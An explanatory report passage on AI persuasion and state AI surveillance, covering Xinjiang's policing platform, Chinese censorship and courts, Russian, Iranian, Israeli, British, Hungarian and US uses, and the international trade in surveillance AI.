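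The participants in these experiments were paid to sit through an argument, which people rarely do for a government or a company. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. When a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against some participants' existing views without telling them it was trying to persuade them. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points in another group after a single open attempt at persuasion.

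This is the best evidence so far against the idea that whoever controls the chatbots will control what people think, but it covers only one policy and two months. A government could make its chatbots bring up politics, do so for years and also control the newspapers. Moving everyone by 1 point in the same direction would also be enough to decide a close election. But a government that pushed harder would be easier to notice, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that telling people a chatbot is meant to persuade them makes it less persuasive.

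Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if superhuman persuasion worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of such effects. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect, and opposing campaigns might cancel each other out, but Velez and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: people rarely give a chatbot the chance to persuade them.

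Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a dispute use the same AI, the company that supplies it can decide which positions it will argue for. Ordinary campaigns lack this advantage. The winner of an AI race might have it in every dispute at once if it had no serious competitors.

Detailed knowledge of a person adds little to persuasion. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuasion and found that messages tailored to the individual worked hardly any better than one generic message. Detailed knowledge, such as that in a secret police file, is far more useful for making threats. If the file says where a man works and which school his children attend, an official who wants him to stay away from a protest can threaten his job or his children without having to predict his behaviour or persuade him.

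## How the Chinese government uses AI for surveillance and control

The best-documented case of a government using AI against its own population is in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. In late 2016, the authorities stepped up a campaign of mass detention in the name of fighting terrorism. By 2019, according to credible estimates, they were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps.

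Officials chose many of these people with the help of a computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract to build a program that would collate information about citizens' everyday behaviour and predict terrorism.

Outside researchers have never examined the central system. They know about it from procurement documents, leaked files, the testimony of people who lived under it or worked for it, and a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the app. The organisation obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. Without a password they could not see real data, but they rebuilt many of the screens that officials fill in. A person who knew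 the app recognised the screenshots.

### What the platform in Xinjiang collects and flags

Some of the platform's data comes from machines. Procurement documents list cameras, some with face recognition or night vision, and devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. They also list checkpoints and the entry systems of schools and housing estates. The app's code shows that the platform also draws on records of electricity use and package deliveries.

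Officials collect the rest of the data by hand. Since 2014, Xinjiang has sent 200,000 employees of government agencies, state companies and public institutions to make regular home visits. The app prompts officials to enter details such as a person's height, blood type, political affiliation and bank account, and the platform links all of this data to the person's national identity number.

The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who have gone on the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission and those who have collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Most of the other types have nothing to do with religion. They include people who use an abnormal amount of electricity, have given up their smartphones or seldom use their front door. The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Telegram and many virtual private networks, which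 people use to get around China's internet controls.

When the platform flags something as irregular, it sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. If someone has stayed abroad too long, for example, the official questions that person or their relatives about where they went, why, and whom they know there. If the traveller is present, the official also searches their phone. The official fills in a form saying whether the person seems suspicious. Police and other administrators decide whether to detain anyone, apparently without involving prosecutors or courts.

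The platform also sends alerts to checkpoints, so it can restrict the movement of people who are not in a camp. Depending on how threatening the authorities think someone is, they may confine that person to their home or registered district, or keep them out of public places. Human Rights Watch compares this with the Mao era, when the police could detain anyone found outside their home district. The new controls vary from person to person, so most workers can still move to where their labor is needed.

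### From a flag to a camp

In the week to 25 June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked police bulletin. The bulletin is part of the China Cables, classified documents from 2017 that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fullest breakdown of what happened to the people flagged.

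| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Officials could not act for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Others | 419 | 2% |

The police sent 22 people to a camp for each person they detained on criminal grounds. Some of the people officials could not act on had probably disappeared or died, since the bulletin mentions people nobody could find and dead people whose identity cards someone else was using. If officials had found everyone, the share in the camps might have been even higher. This is close to the extreme case of a government that would rather detain every innocent person its system flags than miss a plotter.

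The bulletin doesn't explain why the platform picked these people. The best evidence of the reasons is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, which an anonymous source in Xinjiang sent to Radio Free Asia in 2018. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) sets out the reasons officials recorded, usually in a sentence or two. One woman had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered. Another woman had stayed overnight in a different city in 2013, and one man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s.

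Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10 per cent of these detentions, and even in that group they did not accuse anyone of committing or planning violence. About four in five people in this group were detained because of something a relative had done, such as downloading a forbidden video.

The Aksu list also suggests that the authorities singled out Uyghurs, although most of the app's rules apply to everyone. Uyghurs make up 80 per cent of the population in that part of Aksu, but Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur. Neutral rules about phones and electricity would have caught some of the other 20 per cent. Ethnicity must therefore have affected the selection, either in the central system or when officials decided whom to detain.

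Both leaks are probably genuine. An expert on classified Chinese documents found that the China Cables matched the official templates exactly. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names on the Aksu list as those of close relatives. ICIJ has since reported on a third leak, the Xinjiang Police Files, which includes visual evidence of prison-like conditions in the camps.

### How much of it was AI

Much of the platform seems to consist of simple rules. For example, if the person driving a car is not its registered owner, the platform prompts an official to investigate. A clerk could apply that rule to a few cars, but not to a whole region's traffic.

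AI's clearest contribution was recognising people and vehicles. The platform locates people through cameras that can identify faces or read number plates, and the app used software from the Chinese company Face++ to check people against their identity photos. The central system might also use more advanced methods to find patterns in the data, but there is little evidence either way. The documents expert who examined the China Cables called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgement, but that claim goes further than the app's code supports and doesn't fit what an official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019.

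This official said that every district had an arrest quota. To meet it, officials began to detain people more or less at random, including drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they thought lazy, and accused them of extremism. They did not use prediction to choose these people. Later, tired officials stopped taking the missions seriously. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in his fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that all was well.

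The police had orders to follow the platform without question, even though early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk. The official's account suggests those orders only partly worked. A state that needs 200,000 people to gather and check its data depends on their diligence, and their exhaustion gave some villagers a little protection. A language model that could question people by phone and compare their answers with their location records would not get tired or feel sorry for anyone. Nobody has reported such a system in Xinjiang, but current AI could do much of that work.

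Xinjiang's platform also shows that a government needs little AI to control people if it has enough officials and no courts to stop it. China did this in 2017 without being ahead of the United States in AI.

### The government's explanation

The Chinese government says it is fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism in Xinjiang. Riots in Urumqi, the region's capital, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them from China's Han majority, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. In 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

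The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the camps were vocational training centres, where trainees' personal freedom was fully guaranteed and they could go home regularly. It also said Xinjiang had not had any terrorist incidents in three years.

The leaked manual for running the camps contradicts the embassy's description. It orders staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes during toilet breaks, and let people out only for illness or other special circumstances. It also sets a minimum stay of one year, although some former detainees say they left sooner.

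The claim about terrorist incidents is harder to assess, because the government tightly controls information about violence in the region. Even if it is true, it doesn't explain why a call from a sister abroad was a reason to detain someone. Whether the campaign amounted to genocide depends on what its leaders intended, which can't be determined from the design of a police app.

### Cameras and police platforms in the rest of China

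Xinjiang's surveillance is unusually intrusive, but its basic design resembles what the police are building across China. In January 2020 a procurement document showed that CETC had built a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for about $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. The document doesn't show how the police use the platform.

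China had about 176 million surveillance cameras in 2016, including private ones. Many cities now feed their cameras and other sensors into a "city brain", a control centre that serves both the police and ordinary services such as rubbish collection. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) traces how one works in Pudong, a district of Shanghai that had at least 290,000 cameras in 2021. A town in the district ordered software to spot illegal parking and unlicensed street sellers, watch for gathering crowds and raise an alarm, which could go up to the district's control centre. The order didn't specify what kind of crowd should set off the alarm.

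An earlier Shanghai system, the "Public Security Brain", was openly meant to stop crimes before they happened. In 2025 many local police forces announced they had added models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often to assess risks and dispatch officers. One county in Gansu said its new platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles.

Much of this evidence comes from tenders, company websites and state media, so Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank founded by the Australian government, did not have to rely on the Chinese government's critics for it. But a tender shows only what an agency wanted to buy. A police newspaper reported that a city brain in Hangzhou led officers to a fugitive within 17 minutes, though such a newspaper has far more reason to report successes than failures. Ryan and colleagues think city brains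 are still at an early stage in using language models.

There is better evidence that the police can identify people after the event. In 2022, during protests against China's strict Covid-19 lockdowns, some protesters covered their faces and never spoke to the police. Officers still traced them, went to their homes and warned them not to protest again. The police could do this using records of who had been there, without predicting who would join.

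### What social credit is

China's social credit system is mostly a collection of blacklists and of records on whether companies obey regulations. No AI gives every Chinese citizen a single social credit score, though many people outside China believe one does.

The best-known blacklist belongs to the Supreme People's Court. It names people who have failed to comply with a court judgment, often by not paying a debt, and can stop them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. It restricts movement, but it follows from a court case and doesn't require AI. The list is public, so Human Rights Watch could use it to check the Aksu spreadsheet. Of nearly 200 identity numbers in the spreadsheet, two were on it.

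Some of the confusion comes from towns that experimented with giving residents points for good behaviour, and from Sesame Credit, an opt-in commercial score. Neither is a national rating of citizens. The Chinese state does use software to score some people, but the clearest examples are criminal suspects and prisoners.

### Courts and prisons

In Shanghai, prosecutors and judges can use software from the company iFlyTek to help assess how dangerous a suspect is when they decide whether to arrest someone or suspend a sentence. The software, known as the 206 System, has been in use since 2019. Two academics with inside access found that decisions about arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but did not fully disclose its data, methods or accuracy.

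The Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would only assist and would never make rulings. But AI that only assists can still have a great deal of influence if disagreeing with it takes effort. Shanghai's prosecutors now have language models that recommend charges and sentences. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form for a superior. The same applies if the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case. In both of these published examples, the prosecutor has to do extra work to be more lenient than the model.

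Officials say such systems are meant to improve efficiency, which is plausible because China has large case backlogs and too few trained lawyers. A similar system in Anhui province reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent. AI probably has little effect on who is found guilty, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. It could have more effect on who is detained before trial and how long they stay in prison.

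Chinese prisons also use AI to monitor and score inmates. State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023, many of which track inmates' locations in real time. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face-recognition roll call flagged prisoners who seemed angry, and a psychologist then intervened. Fujian's prison service says it uses DeepSeek to predict inmates' behavior from their communications, family backgrounds and risk reports. One company sells software that rates a prisoner's "degree of viciousness".

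Unlike a government trying to forecast dissent nationwide, a prison already has its subjects under constant observation and can keep checking its predictions against what they do. But no published figures show how accurate these predictions are, and a prisoner who looks angry may have no intention of harming anyone.

### Censorship by machine

AI now carries out much of China's online censorship. The law makes companies responsible for what their users post, so every platform needs a way to find forbidden material. Large companies such as Tencent and Baidu have built software for this and sell it to smaller ones. Baidu's software scans text, images, sound and video, and estimates how likely each item is to break the rules. Depending on the estimate, it blocks the item, slows its spread or sends it to a human reviewer. Users who repeatedly break the rules build up a risk score and face heavier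 penalties.

Deleting a critical post can draw attention to it. Ranking software can instead push the post far down the search results and promote patriotic posts, which makes official views look more popular than they are. Since 2022, Chinese regulations have required recommendation algorithms to follow "mainstream values".

People still make the difficult decisions about what to censor. Ryan and colleagues studied 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers wanted political judgement, because software struggles with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Communist Party considers sensitive. The most common salary was only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. Reviewers also had to report the software's mistakes so that engineers could correct them, which helps automate the reviewers' own jobs.

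Chatbots must also pass a political test. A national standard issued in 2025 requires developers to test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and to leave out any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable". The government can therefore limit which positions every company's AI will argue for, without owning the best model or winning an AI race.

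The system is weakest in minority languages. DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because companies can make little profit from so few speakers, so the state is paying for the work itself. A national laboratory in Beijing, set up in 2023, is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. It wants to use them in a platform that would follow online opinion, detect emotion in text and video, and give early warning of trouble. The laboratory says this will stop false rumours from damaging ethnic unity.

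Most of this is still research, though officials have begun to test some of it. Companies continue to advertise for reviewers who can read Uyghur and Tibetan. For now, a post in Tibetan may escape a filter that would catch the same message in Chinese, but better language models would close that gap.

### Watching and harassing critics

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts that seemed to belong to people linked to Chinese government bodies. Some of these users had asked for help writing proposals for large systems to monitor social media. They appeared to be individuals using a convenient tool at work, so their requests don't show that the government had adopted ChatGPT or built the systems.

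OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to the reports, one province had 300 people doing this work, and other provinces had similar teams. The teams ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers for tasks such as monitoring and profiling. OpenAI could ban the user, but it could not switch off models the police ran themselves.

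The user may have exaggerated to impress superiors, and many of the user's claims are impossible to check. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of them. The reports described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and such material had spread online in August 2023. The reports also described filing thousands of false complaints to try to get another critic's X account restricted. OpenAI found the account restricted but could not confirm why.

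One operation had almost no visible effect. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead without it. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and most of the posts on X got no response. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

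Inside China, the same police could also act against people offline. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a single tweet in support of Taiwan. In other cases, officers might lie about a suspect to the person's boss or landlord, or hang posters about them in their hometown.

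## How other governments use AI for surveillance and control

By March 2022, at least 97 of 179 countries were using AI for public surveillance. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, compiled this count from published sources for his *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (2022). He found public face recognition in 78 countries, data-driven policing such as crime prediction in 69, citywide networks of cameras and sensors in 64, and automated monitoring of social media in 38.

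His first count, in 2019, was 75 countries, according to Biometric Update's *Carnegie report says facial recognition and AI surveillance spreading faster than thought*. Some of the increase may only reflect better documentation. According to IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, many of the sources for Canada in that edition had nothing to do with AI surveillance. The index also treats a country with a few cameras in one town the same as one that watches its whole capital.

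The number is probably higher now, but later reports measure other things. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, covers only 38 countries in its 2026 report on the internet and does not count AI surveillance. In April 2026 Britain estimated that about 100 countries had bought commercial spyware, according to HEAL Security, but spyware breaks into phones and does not necessarily use AI.

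Of the 97 countries in the index, 52 were democracies (Feldstein 2022, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*). The police in every country look for people who don't want to be found, so owning these tools does not make a government repressive. Three questions help separate ordinary policing from social control: whether the law limits what officials may do with a tool, whether a court can review what they did, and whether peaceful opposition is the target. Few cases are as clear as Xinjiang, where police and administrators sent people to camps for phoning relatives abroad, apparently without involving a court.

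### Russia

Moscow began adding face recognition to its street cameras in 2017, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The Digital Gulag’*. The International Press Institute reports that the system now uses more than 180,000 cameras and includes a metro network called Sfera ("Sphere"). In 2021, after protests over the imprisonment of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the police used face recognition to find protesters, sometimes weeks later.

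The police have also used it to stop people before a protest. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reported that it helped them detain 43 people in the metro on Russia Day, a national holiday, on 12 June 2022. The report cited OVD-Info, a group that tracks political arrests. Officers told some of those detained that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", which meant the police would have detained them whatever they were doing.

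OVD-Info counted at least 141 such preventive detentions that year. *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, a Reuters investigation reprinted in Dunya News, draws on interviews with 29 people whom the police had stopped in the metro. All but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 heard officials mention Sfera.

The police did not have to predict who would protest on Russia Day, because they could stop people who had been at earlier protests. This method was crude, and according to Biometric Update it also caught a reporter whom Sfera had matched to a photograph of him covering an anti-war protest months before. The police let him go after several hours, so the mistake had little consequence for them.

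The cameras also help the army find recruits. Over about a month in autumn 2022, police detained at least seven men whom the system had flagged as draft dodgers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022). Many democracies would also look for draft evaders in wartime.

The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) describes a 19-year-old who was contesting his call-up when police detained him in the metro in October 2025. They took him to a conscription centre, where they were reportedly holding about 20 other young men in similar circumstances. Civil Alliance of Russia, the rights group that was helping him, says enlistment offices flag the data of men who challenge their call-up in court.

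Moscow's transport department has confirmed that Sfera uses software from VisionLabs, but the authorities have never fully disclosed how it works. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom police traced with face recognition after he protested peacefully and alone in the metro. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia the year before, and Russia no longer carries out the court's judgments.

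### Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public, and since the mass protests of 2022 many have refused. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that, to find these women, the state has flown drones over public places and installed face recognition at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran (Associated Press, via AccessWDUN, 2025). The investigators believe it also uses cameras on major roads.

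The police also offer a phone app called Nazer, which lets people they have vetted report women who aren't wearing a headscarf in a vehicle by entering the place, time and number plate. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport, according to *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*, and they have continued to confiscate women's vehicles. This part of the system needs hardly any AI, because a person spots the woman and the number plate identifies the car. Iran uses volunteers for some of this work, whereas China relied on officials in Xinjiang.

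National Herald's *Iran using surveillance to target women violating headscarf law* reported that Iran's mission to the UN did not immediately respond to the findings. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran (2025), the surveillance had intensified by late 2025 and the morality police had returned to the streets. The return of the patrols suggests that cameras and informers had not been enough to enforce the headscarf law.

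In January 2026, protests that began over the economy spread across the country. According to the Freedom House report *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the authorities killed thousands of people, with some estimates as high as 30,000, and imprisoned around 50,000. Some had only posted criticism or support for the protesters on social media. The government also cut off nearly all internet access for 20 days, and then for about 88 more after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February.

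When a government shuts down the internet to stop protesters from organising online, it also loses the ability to read what they write there. In May, telecoms companies began selling "Internet Pro", which restored access to the global internet at five times the usual price. Subscribers had to agree to surveillance, so the government could closely watch the people it let back online.

### Israel and the Palestinians

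The Israeli military has worked on a programme to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. The programme combines face recognition with smartphones and video cameras (Feldstein, 2022).

The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, an August 2025 investigation with two Israeli partners, found that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was recording millions of calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The agency stored them on Microsoft's commercial cloud, Azure, which had nearly limitless space. The investigation relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence, according to TRT World.

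Most wiretaps start with a suspect, but an archive of everyone's calls lets an agency choose a suspect later and listen to what that person said months earlier. According to sources cited in Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025), the Israeli military used such recordings to find bombing targets in Gaza and to blackmail people, detain them or justify killing them afterwards. Storing calls doesn't require AI, but AI that can transcribe and search speech makes such an archive far more useful.

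The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had stored or processed data for it. In a May 2025 statement quoted by Lawfare, Microsoft had said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. In September, Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of service, and it ended the unit's access to the technology, as Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT*.

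In this case, a private company limited surveillance after journalists exposed it. The people on the recordings could hardly have gone to court over a system they didn't know about. The company could impose the limit because the agency was renting its storage. A government with its own data centres, or a second supplier, would not have had to stop. According to Amnesty International, Microsoft still supplies other products to Israel's defence ministry, including for military purposes.

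### Britain and Hungary

Police in London use much the same technology as police in Moscow. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a Metropolitan Police watchlist, which often has 16,000 to 17,000 images. Officers nearby stop anyone who seems to match, and the system does not store the other faces. In a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), or about one arrest for every 2,700 people.

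In February 2024 the facial recognition system misidentified Shaun Thompson, who works to keep teenagers away from knife crime, as a man wanted for a serious assault, and the mistake became a test case. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that the system had confused Thompson with his brother and that Thompson was the victim of the assault. Officers held him for about 30 minutes and tried to take his fingerprints.

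Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police face recognition, so each force writes its own policy. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its policy left officers too much discretion. Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, made a similar argument against the Metropolitan Police. The Met's policy allows cameras in crime hotspots and on the routes to them, at events or sites that need protection, and in places where a wanted person is likely to be. The claimants' lawyers argued that vast areas of London count as hotspots, according to Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police needs effective constraints on live facial recognition use, court hears*.

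The High Court sided with the police in April 2026. It found that the policy contained adequate limits and addressed the risk of discouraging protest, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. Thompson plans to appeal. The government wants to increase the number of camera vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50, and in November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new legislation and an independent watchdog. London's police chief, Mark Rowley, has warned that "clumsy regulations" could "strangle" the technology, according to Clarke's *Pair lose High Court challenge against Met use of Live Facial Recognition*.

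London's police work under limits they wrote themselves. Judges have examined such limits twice and rejected them once. Protesters may pass the cameras, and the man who won the 2020 case believed he had passed them at a demonstration against the arms trade. That isn't evidence that the police are looking for protesters. Most deployments are in crime hotspots, and on the whole this is ordinary policing with a weak legal basis.

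In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches, on the ground that they harmed children, and to use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The maximum fine was 200,000 forints, about €500. The law was clear, but it limited peaceful marchers far more than it limited the police. By most estimates, more than 100,000 people joined the banned march in Budapest that June. The police later said they would not punish those who had attended.

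### The hard case of US immigration enforcement

The United States uses AI to find people who have no right to stay in the country and, according to several lawsuits, to monitor what lawful visitors say. The tools for these two uses overlap, so it is hard to judge the system as a whole.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers carry an app called ELITE, made by the American data company Palantir. It maps people ICE might deport, compiles a dossier on each, and scores how reliable their addresses are. Palantir's systems combine 30 to 40 datasets and cover 20 million people, according to Latin Times' *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People*. ICE's sources include driving records, social security files, number-plate readers and location data bought from advertising companies, as Jacobs describes in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*.

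A senior ICE official said at a border-security trade show that Palantir's technology had raised the agency's success rate in locating its targets from about 27 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, and had reduced research time from hours to 10–15 minutes. Officials at such events have a reason to praise what they have bought, but the claim is plausible because finding an address is much easier than predicting behaviour, and an officer who visits the address soon learns whether it was right.

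The internal safeguards look poor. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that the government never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE, and that ICE gave the app to new officers who had not yet passed background checks. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, replied to Loftus's questions. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has denied that the company is building a database that can be used for surveillance.

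In October 2026 ICE cancelled a competition for a contract worth $5 million to $10 million and moved its system for tracking visa screening onto a Palantir platform. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, reports that ICE's published justification included neither a price nor a reason for choosing Palantir.

Three labour unions sued in October 2025 over a programme known as "catch and revoke". They said the government was using AI to find immigrants with "hostile attitudes" and take away their visas or green cards (The Intercept, 2025). The unions allege that the surveillance covers the online speech of every noncitizen in the country and focuses on universities, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's (2025) summary of their complaint. They also say the government has targeted graduate students for pro-Palestinian views. No court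 has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

The law sets a limit, but the two sides disagree about how far it reaches. The unions argue that the Constitution protects the free speech of everyone who lives in the United States. In a related case, the State Department answered that "a visa is a privilege, not a right" and that the country does not have to admit people who subvert its laws, according to KIOS's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* (2026).

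Courts have begun to review the programme. On 1 October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the unions' case, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group with a lawyer working on the suit. The government had argued that immigration law bars such a case, but it lost on that point because the unions are not challenging any individual's deportation, as Clough (2026) explains in *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens*. In July another judge suspended a related policy that threatened foreign researchers with deportation or the loss of their visas if their work favoured moderating social media. He found that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, according to Tagliasacchi and Snyder (2026) in *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*.

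Review takes time, however, and people change their behavior out of fear before it is finished. The unions needed almost a year just to keep their case from being dismissed. In the researchers' case, one professor said they had stopped publishing opinion pieces for fear of losing a visa, and another academic had already left the country, though neither had been arrested.

The two uses differ in whether they target peaceful opposition. ICE's search for people it can deport depends mostly on their legal status, which makes it closer to ordinary law enforcement, with weak safeguards. Targeting people for their political opinions is social control, even if judges may eventually stop it. The two are hard to separate when the same agencies hold the data for both. Vesteinsson reports that federal officers also carried out extensive surveillance of online activists who organised in response to ICE's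 presence in Minnesota.

### Who sells the technology

A government can buy all of this abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals in face recognition and related surveillance AI, signed between 2008 and 2021. They used software to search company websites and news reports, and had people check the results. China was the largest seller with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215, but together they accounted for only 28 per cent of the total. In "smart city" systems, China had 158 deals and Germany was second with 124.

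The two largest sellers have different customers. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Democracies buy more surveillance AI, largely because they are richer. After Beraja and colleagues adjusted for income and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were about as likely as mature democracies to buy it from any given country, although they bought less of other advanced technology. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. There was no such difference in American exports.

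China's advantage comes partly from its own policing. Chinese companies that win police contracts get access to government data, such as street video, which they can use to train better products. In earlier work, the same economists found that these companies then became more likely to export.

Suppliers in democracies also sell to repressive governments. According to Feldstein, the British arms company BAE has supplied mass surveillance systems to Saudi Arabia and Japan's NEC provides face-recognition cameras there, while Huawei has contracts to build camera networks. European and American companies have sold AI surveillance tools to China, and some of these tools reached an organisation in Xinjiang. An Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police in 2020 had an ordinary police purpose, pursuing drug smugglers. Of the 23 American companies in the trade data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had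 announced bans on some sales to governments or police forces.

Autocracies and weak democracies seem to buy more of this technology in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues compared each country's purchases from China in years with more and less unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, a large but not extreme increase, the chance of a deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the years before or after, and the pattern did not appear in mature democracies, for other advanced technologies, or for purchases from the United States. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the study's broad measure of unrest includes threats and expressions of disapproval.

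Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. The same was true of American surveillance AI, though the evidence is less certain. Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that the technology caused the decline, since a government that wants more control may both buy surveillance AI and rig elections. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons in the same years.

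Only one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. With so few countries, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five.

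## What AI surveillance has been shown to achieve

Governments buy surveillance AI because they expect it to work. The third premise depends on whether it actually does, because foresight gives a government little power if it cannot act on what it foresees.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

In trade data that Beraja and colleagues collected, autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. This makes it misleading to judge the technology by comparing places that bought it with places that didn't. Suppose one city expects 100 protests next year and another expects 40. The first buys face recognition, which prevents 20 protests, and the second buys nothing. Someone who simply compared the first city's 80 protests with the second's 40 might conclude that face recognition doubles unrest, when it actually reduced it.

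Successful deterrence is also hard to measure. A city may seem quiet because its residents are afraid, because they are content, or because the press covers it badly. Beraja points out in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that autocracies with this technology "may end up looking less violent", because they can discourage unrest before it starts. Official accounts are little help, and ChinaFile, a magazine about China, complains that analysts too often mistake official rhetoric for results.

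### Face recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023) is the best attempt to get round these problems. Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared China's 344 prefectures, administrative areas that average about four million people. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, and found 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott something. To measure purchases, they searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies, mostly police, and face-recognition companies.

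When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Directly comparing AI with later unrest would therefore have the same flaw as the comparison of the two cities.

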